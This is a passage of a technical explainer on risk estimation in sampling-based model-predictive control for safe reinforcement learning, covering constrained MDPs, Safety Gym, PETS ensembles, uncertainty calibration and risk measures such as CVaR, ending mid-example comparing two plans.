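# Risk Estimation in Sampling-Based Model-Predictive Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning

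## Safe learning and planning with sampled rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain harmful outcomes, often while it is still learning. One family of methods, called sampling-based model-predictive control, tries to do this by planning. The agent learns a predictive model of its environment, uses the model to simulate many possible courses of action before each move, and picks one that looks both rewarding and safe. The agent's safety therefore depends on an estimate of how dangerous each simulated course of action is.

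Suppose a small wheeled robot must drive across a flat floor to a goal without entering the circular hazard zones scattered around it. It has no equations for how it moves when its motors turn (its dynamics), and no rule for telling from its sensor readings which positions lie inside a hazard. Its only feedback about the hazards is a signal called the cost, which is 1 at every time step spent in a hazard and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studied this case, in which the agent must learn both the dynamics and the constraint from data. Most earlier model-based work assumed that at least one was available beforehand.

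### Reward and cost as separate signals

The usual formal description of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit $d$ that a human chooses. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states. The task is to find the policy that solves

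$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $T$ marks the end of an episode (one attempt, after which the environment resets) and the expectation averages over all the randomness in the environment and the policy.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard would be simpler than limiting the cost, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can calculate in advance which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't ensure safety during training, even when the final policy is safe. Safety requirements also tend to have a point at which they are satisfied,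 beyond which reducing the cost further is of little use, and the limit $d$ specifies that point directly.

Much of the experimental work uses OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for agents that should respect constraints while they train. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives in a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal it travels to a series of positions, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Unsafe elements include hazards (circles on the floor that offer no physical resistance), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. The name "PointGoal1" means the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The suite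 has 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

By default, the robots perceive objects through simulated lidar, a kind of distance sensor. Liu and colleagues replaced those readings with the objects' relative coordinates because a learned model predicts coordinates more easily, so planning is somewhat easier in their version of the task than in the original. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a later benchmark for the same purpose.

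### What counts as satisfying the constraint

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" to mean at least three different things, and a controller can achieve one while failing badly at another.

The constraint above limits a policy's average cost, and experimenters usually check it on the final policy, after training. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard meets this limit. So does a robot that avoids hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth in one, because its expected cost is also 25. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) objects that constraints on expected cost still allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations,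 since the expectation ignores the spread of outcomes. This is slightly overstated for finite episodes with a cost of 0 or 1, where the average number of violations cannot exceed $d$, but the two robots show that policies with very different worst episodes can meet the same limit. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts expected-cost limits in the weakest of its three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that always hold.

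For a robot that works next to people, a more natural requirement is that an episode should rarely contain any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c_t = 1 \text{ for at least one } t\big) \le \delta.$$

The first robot above has a violation probability of 1, the second of 0.025. A simple inequality connects this probability with the expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the fact that the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

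$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{any violation}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of violations}].$$

A designer can therefore guarantee that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation by imposing $d = 0.05$. This limit can be much stricter than necessary, since the second robot already meets the 5% requirement with an expected count 500 times higher. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the two formulations as related but not equivalent, and built a training method that accepts either. The time span the probability covers also matters. A robot that stays safe with probability 99.9% at each step would violate the constraint in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes if the steps were independent.

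Neither requirement covers violations during training if experimenters apply it only to the finished policy. To measure these violations, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. A run respects the limit on average if its cost rate is at most $d/1000 = 0.025$. Their Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at the limit would contain 250,000 violations. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide very high costs early in a long run, and that runs with steady costs and runs with widely fluctuating costs can have the same cost rate.

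Their benchmark results show that the safety of the final policy can be a poor guide to safety during training. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms tested, adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour as it trains. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, its final policies exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as those of unconstrained PPO, but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of the unconstrained rate. The limit permits part of that cost, but judging by the 2.6% alone would still badly misjudge how much unsafe behaviour the training involved. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons report only the return and cost of the policy after training.

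### Planning by simulation

A model-predictive controller does not store a ready-made answer for every state. It works out a new plan at each time step:

1. It reads the current state from the sensors.
2. It samples $N$ candidate plans. Each is a sequence of future actions $X = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$, where $H$ is the planning horizon.
3. It runs each plan through the learned model, feeding every predicted state back in to obtain the next one. The resulting simulated trajectory is a rollout. With an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task, one plan gets several rollouts.
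4. It scores each plan on the predicted rewards and costs.
5. It samples new plans near the good ones, and repeats the simulation and scoring a few times.
6. It executes the first action of the chosen plan, observes where the robot really ended up, and starts again.

Executing only the first action limits the damage from a poor model. The prediction for the eighth step builds on seven earlier predictions and includes their errors, but the robot will have replanned seven times from real observations before it takes that step.

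Planning this way requires a lot of simulation. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 eight-step plans per round for at most about eight rounds, and used an ensemble of four models for the Point robot. Choosing one action for that robot therefore took up to roughly 16,000 rollouts.

Step 5 is a search problem. A plan for the Point robot, with two actuators and eight steps, is a list of 16 numbers, and purely random lists seldom describe good driving. The cross-entropy method (CEM) therefore keeps a probability distribution over plans and moves it towards the better ones. It draws each plan from a Gaussian, $X_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$, with a separate mean and variance for every entry. It then computes a score $J_i$ for each plan and keeps the $k$ plans with the highest scores, the elite set $E$. Finally it refits the Gaussian to them:

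$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in E} X_i, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in E} (X_i - \mu)^2,$$

where the second formula uses the new mean and applies to each entry separately. Liu and colleagues kept 12 of the 500 plans. As the rounds go by, the variance usually shrinks and the samples crowd around one region of good plans. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the variance is small, and returns the best plan it has found.

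Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is the other common search. It has no cut-off between elite plans and the rest. Every sampled plan contributes to the new mean, with a weight that depends exponentially on its score:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(J_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(J_j/\tau)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i X_i.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours high-scoring plans. With $\tau = 1$, three plans that score 10, 9 and 5 receive weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. A temperature near zero gives nearly all the weight to the best plan, and a very high one weights the plans almost equally. Basic MPPI does not update the variance, and it executes the first action of the averaged plan, which the controller may never have simulated. Control engineers usually write the formula with a minus sign and a cost that covers everything the controller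 should minimise, including lost reward, so this cost is broader than the safety cost $c$.

Both searches take the score $J_i$ as given, whether or not predicted entries into hazards lower it. The search alone therefore does not make a controller safe, and the designer must also decide how danger affects the ranking.

### The learning loop

Liu and colleagues first had the robot take 5,000 random steps and recorded the state, action, next state and cost at each one. They used this data to train the dynamics models and a classifier that predicts whether a state violates a constraint. The planner then controlled the robot for an episode, and they added the new steps to the data and refitted the dynamics models and classifier before the next episode. They repeated this until performance stopped improving. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement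 Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses the same basic cycle of planning, executing one action, storing the result and periodically refitting.

Planning with a learned model is attractive in large part because it can reuse stored experience. Ray and colleagues point out that standard model-free algorithms, which learn a policy without a predictive model, must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them if they do not retain old data. A planner that stores its data can reuse a single recorded unsafe event every time it refits its model.

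A classifier cannot learn to recognize hazards without examples of them, and one trained on very few can reach high accuracy by labelling every state safe. Liu and colleagues addressed the shortage by storing safe and unsafe data separately and capping the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training, but this does not help when there are no unsafe examples. They call violations early in training inevitable for an agent without prior knowledge, and aim to keep the number small. That aim is defensible for their example of a tomato-picking robot that damages some of the crop, but not for a robot that could injure a bystander. They themselves suggest collecting unsafe data from historical records or in a simulator.

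Avoiding violations from the first step requires additional knowledge. Koller and colleagues assume a rough prior model of the dynamics, reliable bounds on its error, and a backup controller that keeps the system within its constraints once it has entered a known safe region, such as the centre of a lane for a self-driving car. Their planner accepts an action only if it can also find a way back to that region. Kaypak and colleagues assume less. Their robot starts in a safe state and carries a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so it can learn which states are unsafe without entering them, but it must still learn how its actions move it.

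The starting point matters for methods without a planner too. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for policies that improve by small updates. Write $V_t$ for the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit after $t$ updates, negative if it is within the limit. Under their assumptions, with high probability,

$$V_t \le \Pi_t V_0 + (1 - \Pi_t)\,\bar{c},$$

where $\Pi_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks with each update, and $\bar{c}$ is a margin for estimation error. A policy that starts safe stays within that margin throughout. One that starts unsafe violates the constraint at first and works the excess off.

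### From prediction to violation

The robot from the earlier example is now partway through training and close to a hazard. The planner is comparing a straight path past the hazard's edge, with a predicted reward of 1.0, and a detour, with a predicted reward of 0.8. It rolls out each path with each of its four models. The straight path stays clear of the hazard in three rollouts and touches it for one step in the fourth. The detour stays clear in all four.

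The planner must now combine the four predicted costs for the straight path, 0, 0, 0 and 1, into one number. Their mean is 0.25 and their worst case is 1. The conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, can fall anywhere between the two. If the planner subtracts half the mean cost from the reward, the straight path scores 0.875 and wins. If it rejects any plan whose worst rollout enters a hazard, the robot takes the detour. The robot's path therefore depends on how the planner handles risk, even when the models and rollouts are the same.

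The environment records an actual cost of 0 or 1 only after the robot acts. If the one model that predicted a hazard was wrong and the straight path was safe, the detour gave up reward without preventing a violation. At another hazard, all four models may wrongly predict a clear path, and then even the strictest rule lets the robot drive in. Either outcome is added to the stored data, which changes the next model and its rollouts. The number of violations at the end of training depends on all of these steps, so when one controller has a lower count than another, the risk measure is only one possible cause.

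## How a learned model yields a spread of predicted trajectories

The straight path in the last example had four predicted costs because the planner simulated it with four models. Planners often simulate each candidate plan more than four times. The rollouts differ because the models make different predictions and because each model adds random noise to its own. This way of producing rollouts comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018).

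### Networks, ensembles and particles

Given a state and an action, each PETS network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean and a variance for every state variable. For one variable, write $m$ for the predicted mean, $v$ for the predicted variance and $y$ for the value that actually followed. Training minimises the sum of

$$\frac{(m-y)^2}{v} + \log v$$

over the recorded transitions. Dividing by $v$ makes an error expensive when the predicted variance is small, and the $\log v$ term discourages large variances. If the data contain many similar transitions, the best $v$ is their average squared distance from $m$. The variance therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove.

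The variance does not show whether the network had enough data to learn from, so Chua and colleagues trained five networks, each on its own resample of the data. Each resample is drawn at random, with replacement, and has as many transitions as the original data, so on average it includes about 63% of the distinct transitions. The networks tend to disagree more where data are sparse. Their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

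One candidate plan then becomes many rollouts as follows:

1. The planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one a network.
2. It feeds each particle and the plan's first action into the assigned network, and draws the particle's next state at random from the Gaussian that comes out.
3. It repeats this with the second action, the third and so on, up to the planning horizon.

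Each particle traces one rollout, and all 20 rollouts follow the same actions but end in different states. PETS averages the predicted reward over them and does not otherwise use the spread. A safe planner can instead compute a cost for each rollout, which gives it 20 samples from a distribution of costs.

Chua and colleagues tested which parts of this design mattered on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of Gaussian networks produced the highest reward on every task except the simplest, and a single network without a predicted variance produced the lowest. Recent safe planners have kept most of the design. The controller that Kaypak and colleagues published in 2026 still uses an ensemble of Gaussian networks trained on resampled data and draws each next state at random. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the same kind of ensemble but uses the rollouts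 to learn a safety filter.

### One model per rollout, or a new one at each step

PETS has two versions, which Chua and colleagues call TS∞ and TS1. In TS∞, the planner uses the same network for a particle throughout the rollout. In TS1, it draws a network at random for every particle at every step. Kaypak and colleagues redraw the network at each step, which *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes as the typical practice. The planner in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps one network per particle.

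The choice can change the predicted spread a great deal. Suppose each model misjudges the robot's sideways movement by a constant amount per step, and that these errors vary between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a rollout uses model $b$ throughout, its error $e_b$ repeats at every step, and after $n$ steps the total is $n e_b$. If the planner redraws the model at each step, the total is a sum of $n$ independent errors, which partly cancel. The standard deviations are

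$$\text{one model throughout: } n\sigma, \qquad \text{new model at each step: } \sqrt{n}\,\sigma.$$

After 25 steps the spread is $25\sigma$ in the first case and $5\sigma$ in the second. The difference matters most for rare outcomes. Take $\sigma$ = 1 cm, and put the edge of a large hazard 10 cm to the side of the average predicted position. If the errors are Gaussian, the share of rollouts that end beyond the edge is:

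| Steps | Spread, one model throughout | Share beyond the edge | Spread, new model at each step | Share beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 cm | 11% | 2.8 cm | 0.02% |
| 25 | 25 cm | 34% | 5 cm | 2.3% |
| 100 | 100 cm | 46% | 10 cm | 16% |

With the same models and plan, redrawing the model reduces the estimated risk by a factor of about 500 over eight steps, the horizon that Liu and colleagues used.

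This calculation assumes that errors add up, that they are independent between models, and that the planner has many models to draw from. Real dynamics can damp or amplify an error, as when a balancing pole starts to tip. A model's error can also change from state to state, and if it changes sign often enough, it partly cancels even when the rollout uses one model throughout. Environmental noise also narrows the gap, because fresh noise at each step adds up the same way under both schemes. With 5 cm of noise per step, the spreads after 25 steps would be about 35 cm and 25 cm.

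Redrawing has a further problem with only five models, because the average of five independent errors is rarely zero. In the example, that average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45 cm per step, so after 25 steps the centre of all the rollouts is typically about 11 cm off. Redrawing gives a spread of at most about 5 cm around that centre, so the real robot will often end up more than two standard deviations from it.

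Chua and colleagues argue for keeping one model throughout a rollout because the true dynamics do not change from step to step. Each model is one guess at those dynamics, and a rollout that switches between models follows none of them. They also found that how particles were propagated had only a small effect on performance, but they measured reward averaged over particles. An average can be nearly right when the spread around it is badly wrong, so this result is weak evidence about estimates of rare, unsafe outcomes.

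In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint about redrawing, that its rollouts spread too widely. *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had likewise reported that the predicted uncertainty of one-step models tends to keep growing along a trajectory and does not match the spread in the data. The disagreement is partly about what the spread should represent. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare it with the variation between repeated runs in the real environment, which contains no model uncertainty. Their method, Infoprop, therefore removes the estimated model uncertainty from the rollouts and stops a rollout once too much of that uncertainty has accumulated. This makes sense for generating realistic training data, but a planner estimating danger also needs to account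 for model uncertainty. In the example with four models, removing their disagreement could remove the only warning of the hazard.

### Separating randomness from lack of knowledge

If each rollout uses one model throughout, the planner can group the rollouts by model and split the variance of a predicted state $s$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\operatorname{Var}(s \mid b)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid b]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

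where $B$ is the number of models. The aleatoric part is the average spread among rollouts from the same model. The epistemic part is the spread between the models' average predictions. The distinction is useful because collecting data can reduce the epistemic part, whereas the robot can only avoid or tolerate the aleatoric part.

In practice the split is imperfect, partly because there are few rollouts. With twenty particles and five models, each model gets four rollouts. Even if all five models were identical, the averages of these small groups would differ by chance, with a variance one quarter as large as that of the noise, and the formula would count this variance as epistemic uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty also interact over several steps. If one model predicts that the robot reaches a slippery patch and another predicts that it stays on dry floor, their estimates of the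 noise differ because they predict different positions for the robot.

A planner that redraws models at each step cannot group its rollouts by model. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes et al. (2023) present RAZER, a planner that penalises aleatoric uncertainty and seeks out epistemic uncertainty. They therefore propagate mean predictions alongside the random particles. They measure how far the models disagree along these mean predictions, and estimate the noise separately by averaging the variances that the models output for the particles. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) use a simpler measure, the variance over all particles. They acknowledge that it does not fully separate the two uncertainties, but found it adequate for steering a planner away from unfamiliar states.

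A mistake in training can also make the noise estimate meaningless. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian, which has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and trains on the sample's squared error from the observed value $y$. On average this error is $(m-y)^2 + v$, which is smallest at $v = 0$ however noisy the environment is. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step error. RWM-U's designers had attributed the low values to low randomness in the environment. In Singh's tests on synthetic data with known noise, this loss produced estimates 22 times too small, while the standard Gaussian loss recovered nearly the right level.

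### Predicting the cost of a rollout

The rollouts so far contain only states, so the planner must identify which states are unsafe to compute the rollouts' costs. If the designer can write down a rule, such as "the gripper must stay out of this box", the planner can check every predicted state directly. For box-shaped regions, Vlastelica and colleagues speed this up by fitting a Gaussian to the predicted states at each step and calculating how much of it lies inside the box. This approximation can be misleading when half the rollouts pass to the left of a hazard and half to the right, because the fitted Gaussian is then centred in the hazard, where no rollout went.

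Without such a rule, the planner needs a learned classifier like the one Liu and colleagues trained. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trains an ensemble of classifiers for its planner, CARL. For each state, CARL averages the ensemble's predicted probabilities of catastrophe, then adds up these averages along the trajectory. The total can exceed 1 (eight states with a probability of 0.2 each give 1.6), so it is better read as an expected number of unsafe steps than as a probability.

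Zhang and colleagues first train in a range of "sandbox" environments, such as simulators, to get enough examples of unsafe states. Catastrophes there do no damage and generally do not end the episode. Someone must still label the unsafe states, and the labels help only to the extent that these states resemble unsafe states in the real environment.

If the classifier misses a hazard, better handling of uncertainty later in the controller cannot correct the error. Suppose 30% of a plan's rollouts enter a hazard. If the classifier detects half of these entries, the predicted frequency is 15%. If it detects none, every rollout has a predicted cost of 0, so the mean, the worst case and any conditional value at risk are also 0. Sampling more rollouts does not correct either error. The search for actions can even make the problem worse, because a shortcut through an undetected hazard appears fast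 and safe, so the search samples more plans like it.

False alarms and missed hazards also differ in how the robot learns about them. A robot that drives into a missed hazard records the cost and can retrain its classifier, but only after at least one violation. If the classifier wrongly marks a safe area as dangerous, the robot stays away and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

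### How well the spread matches the actual errors

A predicted spread is calibrated if outcomes fall within it as often as predicted. For Gaussian predictions, 68% of outcomes should lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Theoretical guarantees often depend on calibration. For example, *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a calibrated model and notes that a neural network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated after training. A planner, however, uses predictions many steps ahead.

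Singh measured calibration over such longer rollouts, using ten 20-second recordings of a walking robot. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of actual values lay within one standard deviation of RWM-U's predictions. Much of the problem arose because the code averaged the five models' predictions at every step and fed the average back into all of them, so their differences could not build up. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%, still less than half of what it should be.

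The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors much better than it measured their size. Its rank correlation with the actual error over 100 steps was 0.90. This was not only because later predictions are worse, since the disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did. A planner could reasonably use such an ensemble to decide which of two predictions to trust more, but the spread would not give it a reliable probability of collision.

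Multiplying every spread by the same constant does not solve this, because restoring the correct one-standard-deviation coverage took a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 over 100 steps. A separate factor for each horizon worked better, but at 100 steps about 16% of outcomes still lay outside two standard deviations, instead of the expected 5%. These large errors matter most for safety. On recordings that the models had not trained on, the corrections gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 tests. Singh studied one robot with one way of walking and did not train a controller, so the results do not show how many violations such errors would cause.

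Shahid and Fleming (2025) tested a wider range of systems in *HopCast*. They compared ways of propagating uncertainty over 300 to 400 steps in five systems of differential equations, including a predator-prey model and a model of a neuron. To measure error, they took nine prediction intervals and summed the squared differences between the share of outcomes that should fall inside each interval and the share that did. Keeping one model per particle gave an average error of 0.075. Pooling all the particles at each step, fitting one Gaussian and drawing new particles from it gave 0.68. These correspond to typical gaps of about 9 and 27 percentage points per interval.

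Shahid and Fleming did not test redrawing the model at each step, but pooling has the same effect in the example above. It breaks the link between a particle and its model, so the spread grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Their pooled intervals were indeed much too narrow. On the predator-prey system with little noise, however, passing only each model's mean prediction forward was better calibrated than keeping one model per particle.

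All of these tests used data broadly like the training data. A robot that is still learning also enters unfamiliar states, where the training loss does not constrain the predicted variance. Chua and colleagues found that the variance sometimes fell to zero in such states and sometimes became extremely large. They limited it to roughly the range found on the training data. This prevents absurd predictions, but it also means that an unusually large variance from a single network can no longer reveal a new situation, so the main warning is disagreement between networks.

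Radic Webster and Flach tested this warning on a simulated cart balancing a pole. They removed all training data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The estimated uncertainty was higher in that region, and a planner that penalised uncertainty spent less time there but earned somewhat less reward. This supports using disagreement to detect unfamiliar states in a simple system, though it does not show that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error.

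Another option, used in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, is to restrict rollouts to states where the model is sufficiently certain and cut them short once too much uncertainty has accumulated. A shortened rollout does not count as a failure, so a hazard just after the cut-off adds nothing to the estimated danger.

### Why all the models can be wrong together

Disagreement between models reflects only the errors they don't share. If the error of model $b$ is $e_b = c + d_b$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $d_b$ is specific to model $b$, the spread between models depends only on $d_b$. If $c$ has a standard deviation of 3 cm and $d_b$ has one of 1 cm, a typical prediction is wrong by about 3.2 cm, but the models differ by only about 1 cm. Training more models improves the estimate of the 1 cm but gives no information about the 3 cm. This would explain why Shahid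 and Fleming found that adding models widened the predicted intervals only up to a point. An ensemble that was still overconfident at that point stayed overconfident however many more models they added.

Models in an ensemble can make the same errors for several reasons. They are trained on resamples of the same recorded data, so a situation missing from that data is missing for every model. They usually have the same architecture and inputs, so if the sensors do not detect whether the floor is wet, no model can account for it. Some ensembles also share much of the network to save computation. In RWM-U, 89% of each model's parameters were identical to those of the others. Singh found that fully separate models reduced the ratio of error to spread by a factor of about 1.8, though their spread was still too small. These models also had more parameters in total, which may account for some of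 the gain.

Suppose the wheeled robot has only braked on dry floor and now approaches a hazard across a wet patch. All five models predict that it will stop in time, and their rollouts lie close together, but the robot slides into the hazard. If the slide adds a single transition to the data, each new resample has about a 63% chance of including it, so on average about two of the five models will train without it. The models' predictions for wet floors may then begin to differ, and the spread may start to reflect the danger, but only after the robot has slid into the hazard.

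## How the predicted costs become one risk number

A risk measure is the rule a planner uses to turn a plan's predicted costs into one number. Below, $C_i$ is the cost of rollout $i$ summed over its steps, and $C_{(1)} \ge C_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge C_{(n)}$ are the same $n$ costs sorted from highest to lowest.

### Six risk measures

Suppose a planner simulates one plan ten times. The robot avoids the hazards in six rollouts and spends one step in a hazard in two more. In the last two rollouts it spends two steps and six steps in a hazard. Six common risk measures give very different numbers for these ten costs:

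| Risk measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i$ | 1 |
| Probability of violation | share of rollouts with $C_i > 0$ | 0.4 |
| Value at risk (VaR), $\alpha = 0.2$ | $C_{(k+1)}$, where $k = \alpha n$ | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_{(i)}$, where $k = \alpha n$ | 4 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 1$ | $\frac{1}{\theta}\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\theta C_i}\big)$ | 3.7 |
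| Worst-case cost | $C_{(1)}$ | 6 |

The expected cost ignores how the hazard steps are distributed over the rollouts, and the probability of violation ignores how long a violation lasts.

Value at risk is the smallest cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the rollouts exceed. Keeping it within a limit therefore means that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the rollouts exceed that limit, which control engineers call a chance constraint. Value at risk does not depend on how high the costs are in those rollouts. If the worst rollout had 60 hazard steps instead of six, the value at risk would still be 1, but CVaR would rise from 4 to 31.

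Entropic risk uses every rollout but gives high costs exponentially more influence. When $\theta$ is small, the risk is close to the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and when $\theta$ is large, it approaches the worst case. The effect of $\theta$ depends on the units of cost, and $\theta$ does not correspond to a fraction of outcomes as $\alpha$ does.

The CVaR formula in the table works only if $\alpha n$ is a whole number. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use a general definition that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000:

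$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(C_i - \eta,\, 0)\Big\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and the sum counts only the part of each cost above it. With $\eta = 1$ in the example, the excess costs are 1 and 5. Dividing their sum by $\alpha n = 2$ gives 3, and adding the threshold gives 4, as before. A threshold of 0 would give 5, so it does not minimize the expression.

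Many planners use a simpler rule that rounds up the number of worst rollouts to average. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) does this for a robot that moves among people or other moving obstacles. With few rollouts, rounding up can understate the risk. For example, with four rollouts that have costs 0, 0, 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the rule rounds $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ up to 2 and averages the two highest costs, which gives 0.5. The exact definition gives 0.83.

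Papers also use $\alpha$ in opposite senses. Han and Zhu use it for the fraction of outcomes in the tail, as here, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means the worst 10%. Pariente and Indelman do the same, although they call it a confidence level. Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2023), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use $\alpha$ for the fraction outside the tail, so the worst 10% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.9$. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, call that fraction $\beta$. Confusing the two conventions can remove nearly all the intended caution. In the ten-rollout example, it would replace the mean of the worst 10%, which is 6, with the mean of the worst 90%, which is 1.1.

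### Why researchers call CVaR robust

The expected cost gives every rollout the weight $1/n$. These weights could be wrong, because an outcome that appears in one rollout out of ten may be more common in reality. CVaR answers the question of how high the expected cost could be if the true weights differed from $1/n$ by a limited factor:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i C_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

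The weighted average is highest when the rollout with the highest cost gets the maximum weight, then the rollout with the next highest cost, and so on until the weights add up to 1. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, exactly $\alpha n$ rollouts get equal weights, so the result is the ordinary mean of the worst $\alpha n$ costs. In the example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the rollouts with costs 6 and 2 each get the maximum weight of 0.5, and the average is again 4.

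This second formula is the dual representation of CVaR. A planner that limits CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore also limits the expected cost under every distribution in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as predicted. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$, where no reweighting is possible, and the worst case at $\alpha = 1/n$, where all the weight can go to one rollout. Entropic risk has a similar dual form, which allows any reweighting of the rollouts but subtracts a penalty that grows as the weights move away from $1/n$.

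The dual form also shows how CVaR works with an ensemble. Suppose five models produce four rollouts each, and $\alpha = 0.2$. Each rollout can then have a weight of at most $1/4$, so all the weight can go to the four rollouts of a single model. CVaR is therefore at least as high as the highest mean cost predicted by any one model. It can be higher, because the four worst rollouts may come from different models.

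However, reweighting can only change how much each rollout counts. In the earlier wet-floor example, every rollout had a cost of 0, so every weighted average was 0 too. CVaR is robust to wrong probabilities for the outcomes the models predict, but not to outcomes they miss.

### When CVaR changes the choice of plan

A planner might compare two plans with 20 rollouts each. Plan A has a reward of 12. Its cost is 0 in 19 rollouts and 10 in the remaining one. Plan B has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 in every rollout. The planner subtracts $\lambda$ times the risk from each plan's reward and picks the plan with the higher score.

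With expected cost as the risk, plan A scores $12 - 0.5\lambda$ and plan B scores $10 - \lambda$. Plan A has a higher reward and a lower mean cost, so no non-negative $\lambda$ makes the planner choose plan B. A limit on mean cost doesn't help either, since any limit that permits plan B also permits plan A.

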